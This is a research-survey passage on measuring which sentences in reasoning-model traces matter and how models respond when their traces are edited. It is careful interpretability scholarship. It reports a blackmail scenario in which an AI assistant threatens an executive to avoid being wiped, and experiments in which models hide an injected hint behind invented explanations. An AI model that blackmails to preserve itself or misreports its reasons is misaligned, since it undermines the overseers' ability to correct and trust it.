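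The score has no sign, so one also has to look at the share of correct answers to see whether a sentence helped. If the sentence had moved the answers from 75 to 100 by the same amounts, it would still get 0.88 bits. The score is also noisy when few replacements differ in meaning, which happens most with calculations because the text before a calculation usually determines what comes next. With only ten usable rollouts, a true share of 50% has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

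The rollouts from just after one sentence can also serve as the rollouts from just before the next one. Even so, a trace of 144 sentences takes about 14,400 rollouts.

### Planning sentences and calculations

An older test, which takes less compute, makes the model answer after each sentence. The software appends "Therefore, the final answer is", collects the answers, and measures how much they changed from one sentence to the next. In the jacket trace, "Now I'll apply the cut to the new price" contains no new figure, so the model may still answer 100, and the sentence would score about zero. The test would attribute the whole change to the next sentence, "100 × 0.75 = 75", although the model almost always writes that sentence after the first.

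Bogdan and colleagues ran both tests on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They had the model attempt 1,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset ten times each. They then picked ten that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories. Calculations were the most common, at 32.7%. Plans made up 15.5%, and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, made up 14.0%.

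When the model was forced to answer immediately, calculations had the most influence. With resampling, plans and expressions of uncertainty scored higher than calculations or recalled facts. In the base-16 trace, the accuracy of the rollouts fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumped at sentence 13. Forcing an immediate answer did not reveal that jump.

The researchers got the same ordering from R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same ten problems. The evidence is limited to those ten problems and two distilled models, and the choice of problems matters. When a model gets a problem right about half the time, its answer isn't settled at the start, so a sentence in its reasoning can determine it. An easy problem would probably have few such sentences or none.

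### Following attention between sentences

Resampling doesn't show how a sentence exerts its influence. Later sentences may keep attending to it. Bogdan and colleagues measured how much attention each sentence received from text at least four sentences later, separately for each attention head. Some heads spread this attention widely, while others, which they call receiver heads, concentrated it on a few sentences. They identify receiver heads by kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values dominate.

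Heads that were strongly selective on half of the problems tended to be strongly selective on the other half (r = 0.67). They attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks, and little to calculations. However, a sentence's attention score had a correlation of only 0.22 with its effect on later sentences as measured by resampling, and self-checks had low counterfactual importance even though they received a lot of attention. The scores also depend partly on a sentence's position in the trace. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the same attention measure to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and also found many planning and self-reflective sentences among the highest-scoring ones, but without a resampling test this can't show that those sentences decided the answer.

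Receiver heads seem to matter more than other heads, but the difference appeared only when the researchers disabled about a quarter of the model's heads. On 32 problems, the model's accuracy was 64.1% with all heads working. It fell to 27.7% when they disabled the 512 most selective of the model's 1,920 heads, and to 37.3% when they disabled 512 other heads in the same layers. With 128 heads disabled, accuracy didn't differ significantly from the baseline in either case.

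A third method tests for direct links between sentences by blocking all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measuring how the next-token probabilities change in each later sentence. In the base-16 trace, this linked sentence 12, which proposes rechecking the 20-bit answer, to sentence 43, which points out the conflict with 19, and to sentence 66, which explains the mistake. These measurements correlated 0.20 with the resampling results overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The two methods should differ somewhat because resampling also captures indirect effects. Blocking attention also puts the model in a situation it never met in training, which may cause some of the measured change.

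### Why one trace is not enough

If researchers remove a sentence, the model may restate it later. If "apply the cut" disappears from line 4 of the jacket trace and comes back in line 7, the answer won't change, and the sentence will look unimportant even if the model can't solve the problem without the idea. Partly for this reason, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that studying a single trace is inadequate. They argue that any claim about what caused an answer concerns the distribution of traces the model could produce.

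To deal with restatements, they cut the trace each time a sentence with a similar meaning reappears, and resample from there. The number of rounds of resampling a sentence survives is its resilience. They then recompute the sentence's importance using only rollouts in which the idea never returns, and call the result counterfactual++ importance.

This method was tested on an invented scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that a company is about to wipe it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The test used four reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, with 20 traces per model that ended in blackmail and 100 rollouts per sentence. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling. Even when these statements did not return, the outcomes diverged by only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan scored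 higher, whereas the ordinary importance measure had given all categories of sentence similar scores.

The low score for survival statements is fairly convincing, since inserting such statements also had almost no effect. The high score for plans is harder to interpret. Rollouts that never contain anything like "I'll threaten to expose the affair" will rarely end in blackmail, whatever the reason the plan is absent. Keeping only those rollouts is therefore close to selecting on the outcome, which probably inflates the score.

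Resampling can also distinguish sentences that cause a decision from those that only accompany it. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. For each of eight prompts, they generated 500 traces and resampled once from every sentence, then grouped similar sentences and averaged their effects. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a no 99% of the time but had hardly any effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer. "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the rate of yes answers by up to 7.5 percentage points.

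Sometimes no single sentence is decisive. On 40 multiple-choice questions, Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B a hint towards a wrong answer and picked traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied longer and longer openings of these traces into prompts without the hint, and sampled 100 rollouts from each. The share of rollouts that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the copied part grew. The hint had apparently biased many small choices, including whether to backtrack, since "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted traces.

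### Sentences the model wrote and sentences from outside

Once researchers know which positions matter, they can try to change the outcome by intervening there. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern, a pause or a similar idea at the five most important positions in traces from the blackmail scenario and a related whistleblowing scenario. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or came from another model's traces or from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy sentences, they sampled candidates from the model at the position itself and kept those with the intended meaning.

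Off-policy sentences mostly changed the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing very little. On-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions. The researchers also had a classifier judge whether the text right around an insertion changed direction, and repeated this on MATH problems:

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: change of plan | MATH: no effect | MATH: change of plan |
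|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Same model, same position | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored on-policy sentences less than half as often, but it changed its plan in response to them only slightly more often. On MATH, it ignored on-policy sentences more often than any other kind, and handwritten sentences changed the plan most. So on-policy edits may only have an advantage in decisions like whether to blackmail someone.

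Handwritten and resampled sentences are also hard to match in content. A handwritten insertion might read "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while the model's own sentence at that position was "However, that's speculative", which challenges the idea it had just proposed. A sentence that fits its context may have a larger effect because it is more specific, regardless of who wrote it. In an extra test, an agent used the model's token probabilities to write more likely insertions, but these were still less effective than resampled ones. This suggests that likelihood alone doesn't explain why on-policy sentences are effective.

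### Cheaper estimates of influence

Both of the following methods keep the original trace and measure how its probabilities change when part of it is missing, so neither generates new text.

Chang (2026), in *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)*, starts by choosing eight positions in the trace, called pivots, where the next token is uncertain or the model's predictions are shifting. DRTC divides the trace into chunks of 16 tokens. At each pivot, it blocks attention to one earlier chunk at a time, for that pivot only, and records the change in the next-token log-probabilities. To get a direction, it subtracts these log-probabilities at the first pivot from those at the last. The score of chunk i is then

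DRTC(i) = Σₖ uₖ · wₖᵢ · δₖᵢ

where uₖ is the weight of pivot k, wₖᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts unreliable effects, and δₖᵢ is the part of the change that lies along the direction. A positive score means that the chunk helped to push the trace the way it actually went.

Chang tested DRTC on 24 traces from each of four small reasoning models. Influence was uneven across chunks, but Chang's description of it as sharply concentrated seems too strong. The median Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all chunks have equal influence and close to 1 if one chunk has nearly all of it, ranged from 0.50 to 0.58. The top 5% of chunks accounted for 23% to 28% of the total. If the scores were pure noise from a normal distribution, their absolute values would have a Gini coefficient of 0.41, and the top 5% would account for 15% of the total.

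The comparison with random spans is better evidence that DRTC detects a real effect. For each pivot, Chang blocked either the span that DRTC associates with it or a random span of the same length. The associated spans had larger effects in all four models. With R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, they had larger effects on 355 of 500 MATH problems. However, Chang matched the random spans for length but not for distance from the pivot. If the associated spans tend to be closer, that could explain part of the gap.

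The rankings also depend heavily on the number of pivots. With four instead of eight, the correlation with the original ranking was only 0.34. A large DRTC score also doesn't necessarily mean that the answer would change. In the most favourable setting, distorting the top-ranked chunks lowered the probability of the correct answer more than distorting random ones in 74% of a selected subset of cases, but the study didn't test whether the model's final answers changed.

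AttriCoT is simpler. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, remove one sentence from the question or the trace, run the model once over the remaining text, and record how probable each later sentence still is. They repeat this for every sentence and fit a linear model:

log P(sentence t) ≈ γₜ + Σ βₛₜ · (1 if sentence s is present, 0 if not)

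The coefficient βₛₜ is the influence of sentence s on sentence t. If each pass removes only one sentence and the fit has no penalty term, βₛₜ equals the drop in t's average log-probability per token when s is removed. A trace of 144 sentences and a short question would need about 150 passes over existing text, compared with 14,400 newly generated rollouts.

The evaluation removed the sentences that each method ranked highest, up to 20% of the preceding text, and measured how far the probability of the target sentence fell. AttriCoT did better than the attention-suppression method of Bogdan and colleagues in 19 of 20 combinations of four models and five datasets. On grade-school word problems, its scores were 3% to 19% higher than those of the stronger suppression variant. On logic puzzles, their scores were nearly equal. The evaluation somewhat favours AttriCoT, because both work by removing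 sentences. It also does not compare AttriCoT with resampling.

AttriCoT measures something narrower than resampling does. It estimates whether the model would still assign high probability to its existing sentences without a given sentence, so a sentence can score low because the text after it already contains all the necessary information. In the jacket trace, deleting "Now I'll apply the cut" would hardly lower the probability of the answer 75 if "100 × 0.75 = 75" still followed.

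### Decorative steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, divide reasoning steps into true thinking, which affects the answer, and decorative thinking, which looks useful but has almost no effect. To test a step, they change its numbers by small random amounts, make the model answer immediately, and see how far the probability of its original final answer moves. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two changes:

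TTS = ½ ( |change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered| )

Suppose the jacket trace contains the check "80 plus a quarter of 80 is 100." Altering this check lowers the probability of 75 from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are altered. The score is the average of the two drops, ½(0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16. With only the first comparison, the check would have seemed hardly to matter.

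On MATH, nearly 60% of steps in Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. The claim that most steps are decorative therefore holds for only some models. High scores were rare. In a 7-billion-parameter R1 model on harder competition problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, and some were self-checks.

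Zhao and colleagues then deleted steps and gave the model the shortened trace. Accuracy largely held when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but fell quickly when they removed high-scoring ones. When they fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on shortened traces, its average output length on MATH fell from 732 to 488 tokens and accuracy stayed at 88%. This is a reduction of a third, to about 67% of the original length, though the paper describes it as a 66% reduction.

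They could also make a model use a correct step it was ignoring. In these cases, the model had checked its work and reached the right result, but disregarded it in favour of earlier errors. They built a steering vector from the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to the hidden states at the tokens of the correct self-checks. At the best layer, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of cases.

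### Whether the findings conflict

Many of these decorative steps would probably have low counterfactual importance too. By both measures, calculations often make little difference, since the model can redo them or would have written them anyway. But a low True-Thinking Score doesn't show that a step had little effect on the rest of the trace, because the test forces an immediate answer. It would miss the decision to convert to decimal for the same reason that forced answers missed sentence 13. The test also relies on altering numbers, so it can't be used on sentences without any, which include many plans.

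The deletion experiment has a similar limit, because the model wrote the remaining steps with the deleted ones still in its context. Once the conversion is written, the model may no longer need the sentence "convert to decimal", but it might never have produced the conversion without it. Removing half the steps from a finished trace is therefore a good test of which steps the model needs to read, but it doesn't reliably show which ones it needed to write in order to produce the rest.

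The studies also cover different parts of the trace. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces after every sentence, forced an answer, and looked for the largest jump in confidence. In three reasoning models on four benchmarks, this jump typically came well before the end, after 13% to 23% of the trace in a Gemma 4 model and 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. The later text often questioned or rechecked the answer but rarely changed it. Bogdan and colleagues left this later text out of their analysis, since they stopped at the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer. A study that includes the rechecking will find more decorative steps.

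To test the boundary, Scalena and colleagues altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition problems. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when the altered numbers came after the boundary and in 61% when they came before it. These results aren't fully comparable, because in the second case the researchers also deleted everything after the boundary, which left the model no later text to recover from. When they altered half of the numbers after the boundary, the answer changed in 28% of runs. So the later text can affect the answer if it contains enough errors, though it seldom does when the model writes it without interference.

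The task also makes a difference. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) resampled traces in which four reasoning models decided whether to refuse a request. The decision varied little between continuations after the first 20% of the trace, and most of the segments it examined had no real effect. This study used rollouts and still found mostly decorative text, so method can't explain all of the disagreement. Many requests are plainly harmful or harmless, and a model can decide on those immediately. Bogdan and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately chose problems that the same model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

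## How models respond when their trace is altered

Suppose researchers change one line of the jacket trace to "80 × 1.25 = 110" and let the model continue. The model will answer 82.50 euros if it takes a quarter off the false figure, or 75 if it redoes the multiplication. Editing the trace controls the answer only if the model uses the edited text, and experiments have found both outcomes. Models often correct a false step in a problem they can solve, but they tend to follow inserted reasoning when nothing in the question contradicts it.

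### Damaging a correct trace

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tests nine open-weight reasoning models on 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems that all nine had solved. The researchers cut each correct trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, made one of seven edits, and had the same model continue from there eight times, for a total of about 2.9 million continuations. A model passed if at least five of the eight continuations reached the correct answer.

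Most models passed nearly every time, whichever edit they faced. Early edits did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, always did worst. With edits at the 30% mark, it passed on 65.3% of problems, compared with 94.0% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 99.3% for QwQ-32B. Recovery depended much more on which model continued the trace after the edit than on which one had started it. QwQ-32B passed on 97.1% of the smallest model's altered traces, while the smallest model passed on only 67.1% of QwQ-32B's.

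These rates probably make the larger models look better than they are. Every problem had to be solvable by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so a 32-billion-parameter model could presumably have started again from the question without much trouble.

Recovery also used extra tokens. The figures below compare the length of each altered trace, without the inserted text, with the original:

| Edit | Median change in length | Range across the nine models |
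|---|---|---|
| A correct step from another model | +6% | 0% to +404% |
| A paraphrase of the whole trace so far | −37% | −62% to +331% |
| Random characters in the last step | +18% | +6% to +502% |
| A Wikipedia paragraph in place of the last step | +158% | +53% to +665% |
| A wrong step | +16% | +9% to +390% |
| A false mathematical fact | +20% | +11% to +392% |
| The start of an unrelated trace in place of the last step | +35% | +21% to +441% |

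Most of the very high figures come from Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, whose traces grew by more than 300% after every kind of edit, even when the edit was a correct step. A wrong step lengthened traces by 58% on average, or 16% if this model is excluded. Irrelevant text lengthened traces much more than a wrong step did.

The models often expressed doubt right after an edit. When a passage about slavery and the US Constitution interrupted a problem about a two-digit number, one model wrote "Wait, hold on" and went back to the problem. In unaltered traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. The rate jumped after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing instead reduced expressions of doubt, because it removed hedges from the text and the models continued in the same confident style. Accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit, even though the paraphrased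 content was still correct.

Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is central to recovery, but their evidence is stronger for some edits than for others. On the logic problems, adding "Wait" straight after an edit at the 10% mark raised the pass rate by about 21 points when the edit had started an unrelated trace, but by only about one point when it had introduced a wrong step or a false fact. The pass rate had little room to improve in those last two cases, so the test can't settle whether doubt helps a model fix an error or only helps it return to the topic.

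### When the error gets through

Models recover much less reliably on problems that are hard for them. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step of a correct solution, deleted everything after it and had the model finish. Gemma 2 9B then gave a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. Llama 3.1 8B, which was less accurate on all three before the alteration, gave wrong answers more often (12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5%).

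The edits differed between tasks, which could have explained the pattern, so Jia and Mu also made the same kind of numerical edit on easy and hard arithmetic problems. Errors carried through to the answer 3.9% of the time on the grade-school problems and 64.5% of the time on the hard ones. The size of the error made little difference, whether the false number was off by one or more than twice the true value. Early edits led to a wrong answer more often than late ones (33.5% versus 22.5%), and von Recum and colleagues also found that position mattered.

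The figure for the harder reasoning tasks is probably too high. In a random sample, human annotators found that 24% of continuations on those tasks followed the error, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. Most of the discrepancy came from misjudged answers. The tasks ranked in the same order in this sample, with 15% of continuations following the error on general knowledge and none on grade-school mathematics.

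R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the one reasoning model in the study, followed errors less often, at 16.8% on the hardest set. However, Jia and Mu edited the solution it wrote after its thinking phase, so this result is weak evidence about edits within a long trace. They also tried to control the response through the hidden states but, as with correctness, found it much easier to predict than to change. A linear probe on Gemma predicted with an AUROC of 0.78 whether an error would carry through, but adding a single probe direction rarely changed the outcome. Adding eight directions at high strength changed it in 14 of 57 cases.

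In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested a wider range of models, from a 3-billion-parameter Ministral to GPT 5.2, on altered partial solutions to grade-school problems. When a solution contained a false calculation such as "9 × 4 = 15", small models lost 50–60% of their accuracy, and larger models lost far less. Being larger helped less when the edit changed a unit, and mid-sized models still lost more than 5% of their accuracy. In one example, the edited solution correctly gives a total jogging time in seconds instead of minutes, but the question asks for hours. A true statement can therefore lower accuracy if it makes the model's next step awkward.

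### Edits that nothing contradicts

A model solving a mathematics problem can use the question to discover that an inserted step is false. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* rules out this check by using questions without a single right answer. Its method, called Thought Injection, uses 50 requests for which one item appears in almost every response. For example, almost every response to "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century" includes Albert Einstein. The researchers added a sentence to the trace telling the model to leave that item out, with either an extreme reason (the model hates humans, and Einstein was human) or a plausible one (pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name).

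They sampled 100 responses per request for each model and type of hint, then asked why the item was missing:

| Model | Item listed, no hint | Item listed, extreme hint | Item listed, plausible hint | Extreme hint acknowledged | Plausible hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

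The first three columns are strong evidence that text in the trace can change the output. They don't show that the same models would accept a false calculation, because leaving Einstein off a list doesn't contradict anything in the request. In a small case study, the model's response also depended on where the researchers put the hint. The model attributed the omission to the user when the hint was in the user's prompt, but wrote "I should avoid Lincoln" when the same hint was in the trace.

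When asked about the omission, the models mostly invented other reasons, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* describes this as concealment, which goes further than the evidence. In Qwen3-8B, the hidden states during these explanations aligned with a direction associated with sycophancy, with a correlation of up to 0.56. But a model might produce a pleasing explanation without any information about what caused its earlier answer. The acknowledgement rates may also be a little low, since the paper counts follow-ups to all 30,000 responses with hints, including those that still listed the item and so had no omission to explain.

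Other evidence suggests that models are bad at recognising edits. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, altered half of the traces they gave to four large reasoning models and warned the models of possible changes. Accuracy was usually only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and often not significantly so. On two of the three benchmarks, most results were no better than chance even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the trace. The models detected changes about as well in other models' traces as in their own, so they don't seem to be more familiar with their own reasoning.

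The models could spot content that was plainly out of place. When Napa and colleagues told them that someone had inserted an irrelevant step and asked which one it was, the models identified it 42.5% to 89.5% of the time. They were right only a few percent of the time when a step had been deleted or paraphrased. This fits the bursts of doubt in the damaged traces, because a model can react to a sentence that doesn't belong without inferring that someone put it there.

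### Editing checklists and rubrics

Some systems have a model fill in a checklist before it decides, so that a person can correct an item and get a corrected decision. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this works, using tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate structure into a decision. In grading, for example, the score is the weighted sum of the rubric items marked true, so if a teacher changes one item from true to false, only one new score is correct.

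They tested 12 models with any built-in reasoning mode switched off. First they checked whether each decision followed from the structure the model had written itself. Then they edited the structure and asked for the decision again. The averages across models were:

| Task | What the researchers edited | Decision followed the original | Decision followed the edit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | True/false rubric items | 63% | 58% | 46% |
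| Checking factual claims | Answers to yes/no sub-questions | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking statements against a table | A database-style query | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | A record of the variables at each step | 46% | 30% | 23% |

The decision followed an edit between 30% and 58% of the time. Somov and colleagues emphasise the drop from the "original" column to the "both" column, but some drop is almost inevitable because "both" can never be higher than "original". Comparing responses to original and edited traces directly gives more mixed results. Edits reduced agreement by about six points in grading, but the models followed an edited table query more often than their own.

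The clearest sign of a model bypassing the edit is in the program task. Qwen3-235B's predictions matched its own record of the variables 74% of the time and the edited record only 17%. The program was in the prompt, so the model could probably run through the code again without using the record. A more capable model can be harder to control through an intermediate step if it has another way to get the answer.

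Stronger instructions didn't help reliably. Telling Qwen3-8B to treat the edited structure as the ultimate truth raised its "both" rate in grading from 52% to 63%, but lowered it in fact-checking from 31% to 21%. Fine-tuning on pairs of responses, with the one that followed the edit marked as better, raised the grading figure to 73% and left the fact-checking figure roughly unchanged. Making the model pass the structure to an external tool that applied the rule worked best. In most cases this brought the gap below three points, since the model only had to copy the edited structure correctly.

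Whether a model should follow an edit depends on what the edit is meant to test. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for faithfulness, inserts counterfactual reasoning and requires the model to change either the stance of its reasoning or its answer. A model that rejects a false step and returns to the right answer could fail this test, though von Recum and colleagues would count the same behaviour as robust.

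### Recovering from the model's own mistakes

The errors so far were off-policy edits, which a model may reject more easily than text it wrote itself. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, looked at mistakes that arose without any intervention. They had GPT-4o label failures, such as invalid inferences and factual errors, in 15,282 traces from 15 models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The recovery rate is the share of traces with at least one labelled failure that still end on the correct answer. ("Detected" failures here are ones that GPT-4o found afterwards. The model that made them may never have noticed.)

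Thinking models, the study's name for reasoning models, recovered two to three times as often as ordinary instruct models on three of six benchmarks. The rates were 40.8% against 17.8% on competition mathematics, 16.8% against 6.3% on a broad knowledge test, and 23.0% against 8.4% on visual puzzles. The two types recovered about equally often on two other benchmarks with images. Instruct models recovered more often on LogiQA2, a logic test (24.5% against 11.1%).

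On the knowledge test, the thinking models had more logical failures than the instruct models (51.1% against 41.4%), so their advantage there came from what they did after a failure. Among traces with a failure, those that included a self-correction were right 39 percentage points more often than those that didn't. This comparison is observational, and the corrected mistakes may have been easier to notice and fix.

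Some of these cases also count as recoveries only because the final answer is correct. Nyandwi and colleagues include lucky guesses in their list of failures and define them as correct answers from wrong reasoning, so every lucky guess counts as a recovery. So does a shortcut that reaches the correct answer. On LogiQA2, instruct models took shortcuts in 34.2% of responses and thinking models in 20.3%, which could explain part of the reversal.

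*How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* provides more direct evidence by changing the checks themselves. It uses a task adapted from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The two models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, solved about 95% of the problems. When the researchers corrected mistakes in the models' checks, or corrupted checks that were right, the accuracy of the final solution changed. So on this puzzle, the content of the trace affects the answer, partly through the checks.

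Bogdan and colleagues had found that self-checks have little counterfactual importance. The two results are compatible because the model can usually still check again after a check is replaced with something else it might have written, whereas corrupting a check puts a false verdict into the text.

A model's own error may become harder to undo as the trace goes on. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut failed traces from Qwen3-4B at ten points and sampled 16 continuations from each. In the examples it gives, continuations from early points often succeeded, but after a certain point the success rate dropped sharply and stayed low. This is compatible with the finding that late edits do less damage, because a late edit to a correct trace follows a lot of correct work, while a late cut in a failed trace preserves the mistake and everything the model has built on it.

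Models can fail to correct a mistake even when given its location. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four instruction-tuned models solved fewer than 40% of problems with that information.

### Recovery can also undo a useful edit

Suppose the jacket trace is heading for the wrong answer, 80, and software inserts "the cut applies to the new price of 100 euros". The trace still contains the earlier claim that the rise and the cut cancel. The model may use the correction, or it may write "Wait", go back to the earlier claim and answer 80. The rechecking that helps a model reject false steps can also lead it to reject correct ones.

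Whether a model should resist edits to its trace depends on how accurate the edits are. Suppose a model answers 60% of problems correctly on its own, and an outside tool inserts a result that is right 80% of the time. If the model always adopts the result, its accuracy rises to 80%. If it adopts a random half of the results and otherwise answers as before, its accuracy rises only to 70%. If the tool were right 40% of the time, always adopting its results would lower accuracy to 40%, while adopting half would lower it only to 50%.

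Ideally, a model would accept good edits and reject bad ones, but Somov and colleagues found that most models followed an edit more often when it made a correct structure wrong than when it made a wrong structure correct. The comparison isn't quite fair, because corrections were possible only where the model had already made a mistake, and those questions were probably harder. However, corrective edits would have to work on those same questions.

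An editor can make a correction more likely to last by placing it early and deleting the text that supports the old answer. Suppressing doubt might help too, but when paraphrasing left less doubt in the trace, the models lost accuracy even though the edit had introduced no errors. They would presumably also be less likely to catch errors that an edit did introduce.

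## The order of reasoning operations

The jacket trace that rechecks 80 × 1.25 and then answers 100 fails because the model keeps checking when it should apply the cut. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) lists 28 elements of reasoning drawn from cognitive science and argues that each one helps only when it is used at the right time and combined with the right other elements. To study timing across many traces, researchers label each sentence with the operation it performs and count how often each label follows another.

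### From sentences to transitions

Sourav and Balwani did this for Boolean satisfiability problems. A Boolean formula contains variables that are each true or false, grouped into clauses. It is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes every clause true. For example, setting B to true satisfies both "A or B" and "not-A or B". Here is an invented trace for those two clauses, labelled with their roles:

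| | Sentence | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I'll start with A. | Planning |
| 2 | Try A true and B false. | Assignment |
| 3 | "A or B" holds. | Verification |
| 4 | "Not-A or B" fails. | Verification |
| 5 | So B can't be false here. | Backtracking |
| 6 | Set B to true instead. | Assignment |
| 7 | "A or B" still holds. | Verification |
| 8 | "Not-A or B" holds now. | Verification |
| 9 | The formula is satisfiable. | Finalization |

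Nine sentences give eight transitions. The transition matrix contains the probability of each next role j given the current role i:

P(i, j) = Pr(next = j | current = i)

Four transitions start from verification. Two lead to more verification, one to backtracking and one to finalization, so the verification row of the matrix contains 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Planning and backtracking always lead to assignment, and assignment always leads to verification, so each of their rows contains a single 1.

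Transition entropy measures how varied the next role is. For verification it is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits, and for the other roles it is zero. Half of the transitions start from verification, so the weighted average is 0.75 bits. Cycle rate measures how often the trace returns to a recent pattern. If a pattern is a pair of adjacent roles and "recent" means the last five transitions, two of the eight transitions are repeats, which gives 25%. (Sourav and Balwani define both measures only in words, so their formulas may differ.)

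Now suppose the model plans, sets the values once, checks clauses for six sentences in a row and answers. This trace also has nine sentences, but its entropy is only 0.49 bits and its cycle rate is 50%.

### Labelling schemes and their errors

One set of labels comes from mathematics education. Alan Schoenfeld based his episode theory (1985) on hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud as they worked on unfamiliar problems. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the theory to DeepSeek-R1's traces on questions from a US college admission test. It used seven episode labels: read, analyse, plan, implement, explore, verify and monitor. The "monitor" label covers remarks such as "But wait, hold on."

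People labelled 3,087 sentences by hand. GPT-4.1, prompted with the annotators' guidebook and some examples, matched their labels on 80.5% of a test set but only 68.1% of all the sentences. The test set was 30% of the data, so the model must have matched about 63% of the rest, which is an odd gap for the same model and kind of prompt. It often mislabelled analysis and calculation as verification, and put 28% of the test sentences in that category, compared with 20% for the human annotators.

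*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan et al., 2025) added an "answer" episode and used GPT-5 to label 410,991 sentences that 15 models wrote while working on 100 olympiad-level problems. In reasoning models, analysis and planning decline over the trace, implementation peaks in the middle, and verification increases towards the end. Non-reasoning models mostly go straight to implementation. Exploration and verification together took up 19.4% of DeepSeek-R1's text, compared with 4.3% of Qwen 2.5 32B's.

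*ReasonOps* (Lee, Queen and Zou, 2026) derives its categories from reasoning traces instead of choosing them in advance. It collects the first three words of every sentence in 44,662 traces from 12 models, keeps 5,464 common openings, and uses a clustering algorithm to group them by meaning. This produces seven operators, including backtracking ("wait no"), hypothesizing ("alternatively perhaps") and inferring ("so the answer"). The method is fast, but it has no category for verification, because "let me think" and "let me verify" both fall under "initiating". Its backtracking label is also broad. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 1,294 backtracking events on graduate-level science questions, and classified 85.4% as only rechecking a single calculation or claim and 1.6% as abandoning the strategy.

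A sequence of labels doesn't record which earlier sentence a check refers to. Some methods recover this by arranging the trace as a tree of solution states. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead draws labelled links between steps, such as "verify" or "attack". It found that reasoning models checked intermediate steps 19.1 times per trace and whole answers 6.1 times. But the attention-blocking scores of Bogdan and colleagues predicted its links barely better than choosing the nearest steps did. So a link that a reader sees in the text may not reflect a strong influence inside the model.

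| Study | Labels | How it assigns them | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | 7 episodes | GPT-4.1 with a guidebook and examples | 68% or 81% of sentences, against people |
| Li, Fan and colleagues | 8 episodes | GPT-5 with a guidebook | 86% of sentences, against people |
| Lee, Queen and Zou | 7 operators | Opening words and clustering | 70–76% of passages, against language models |
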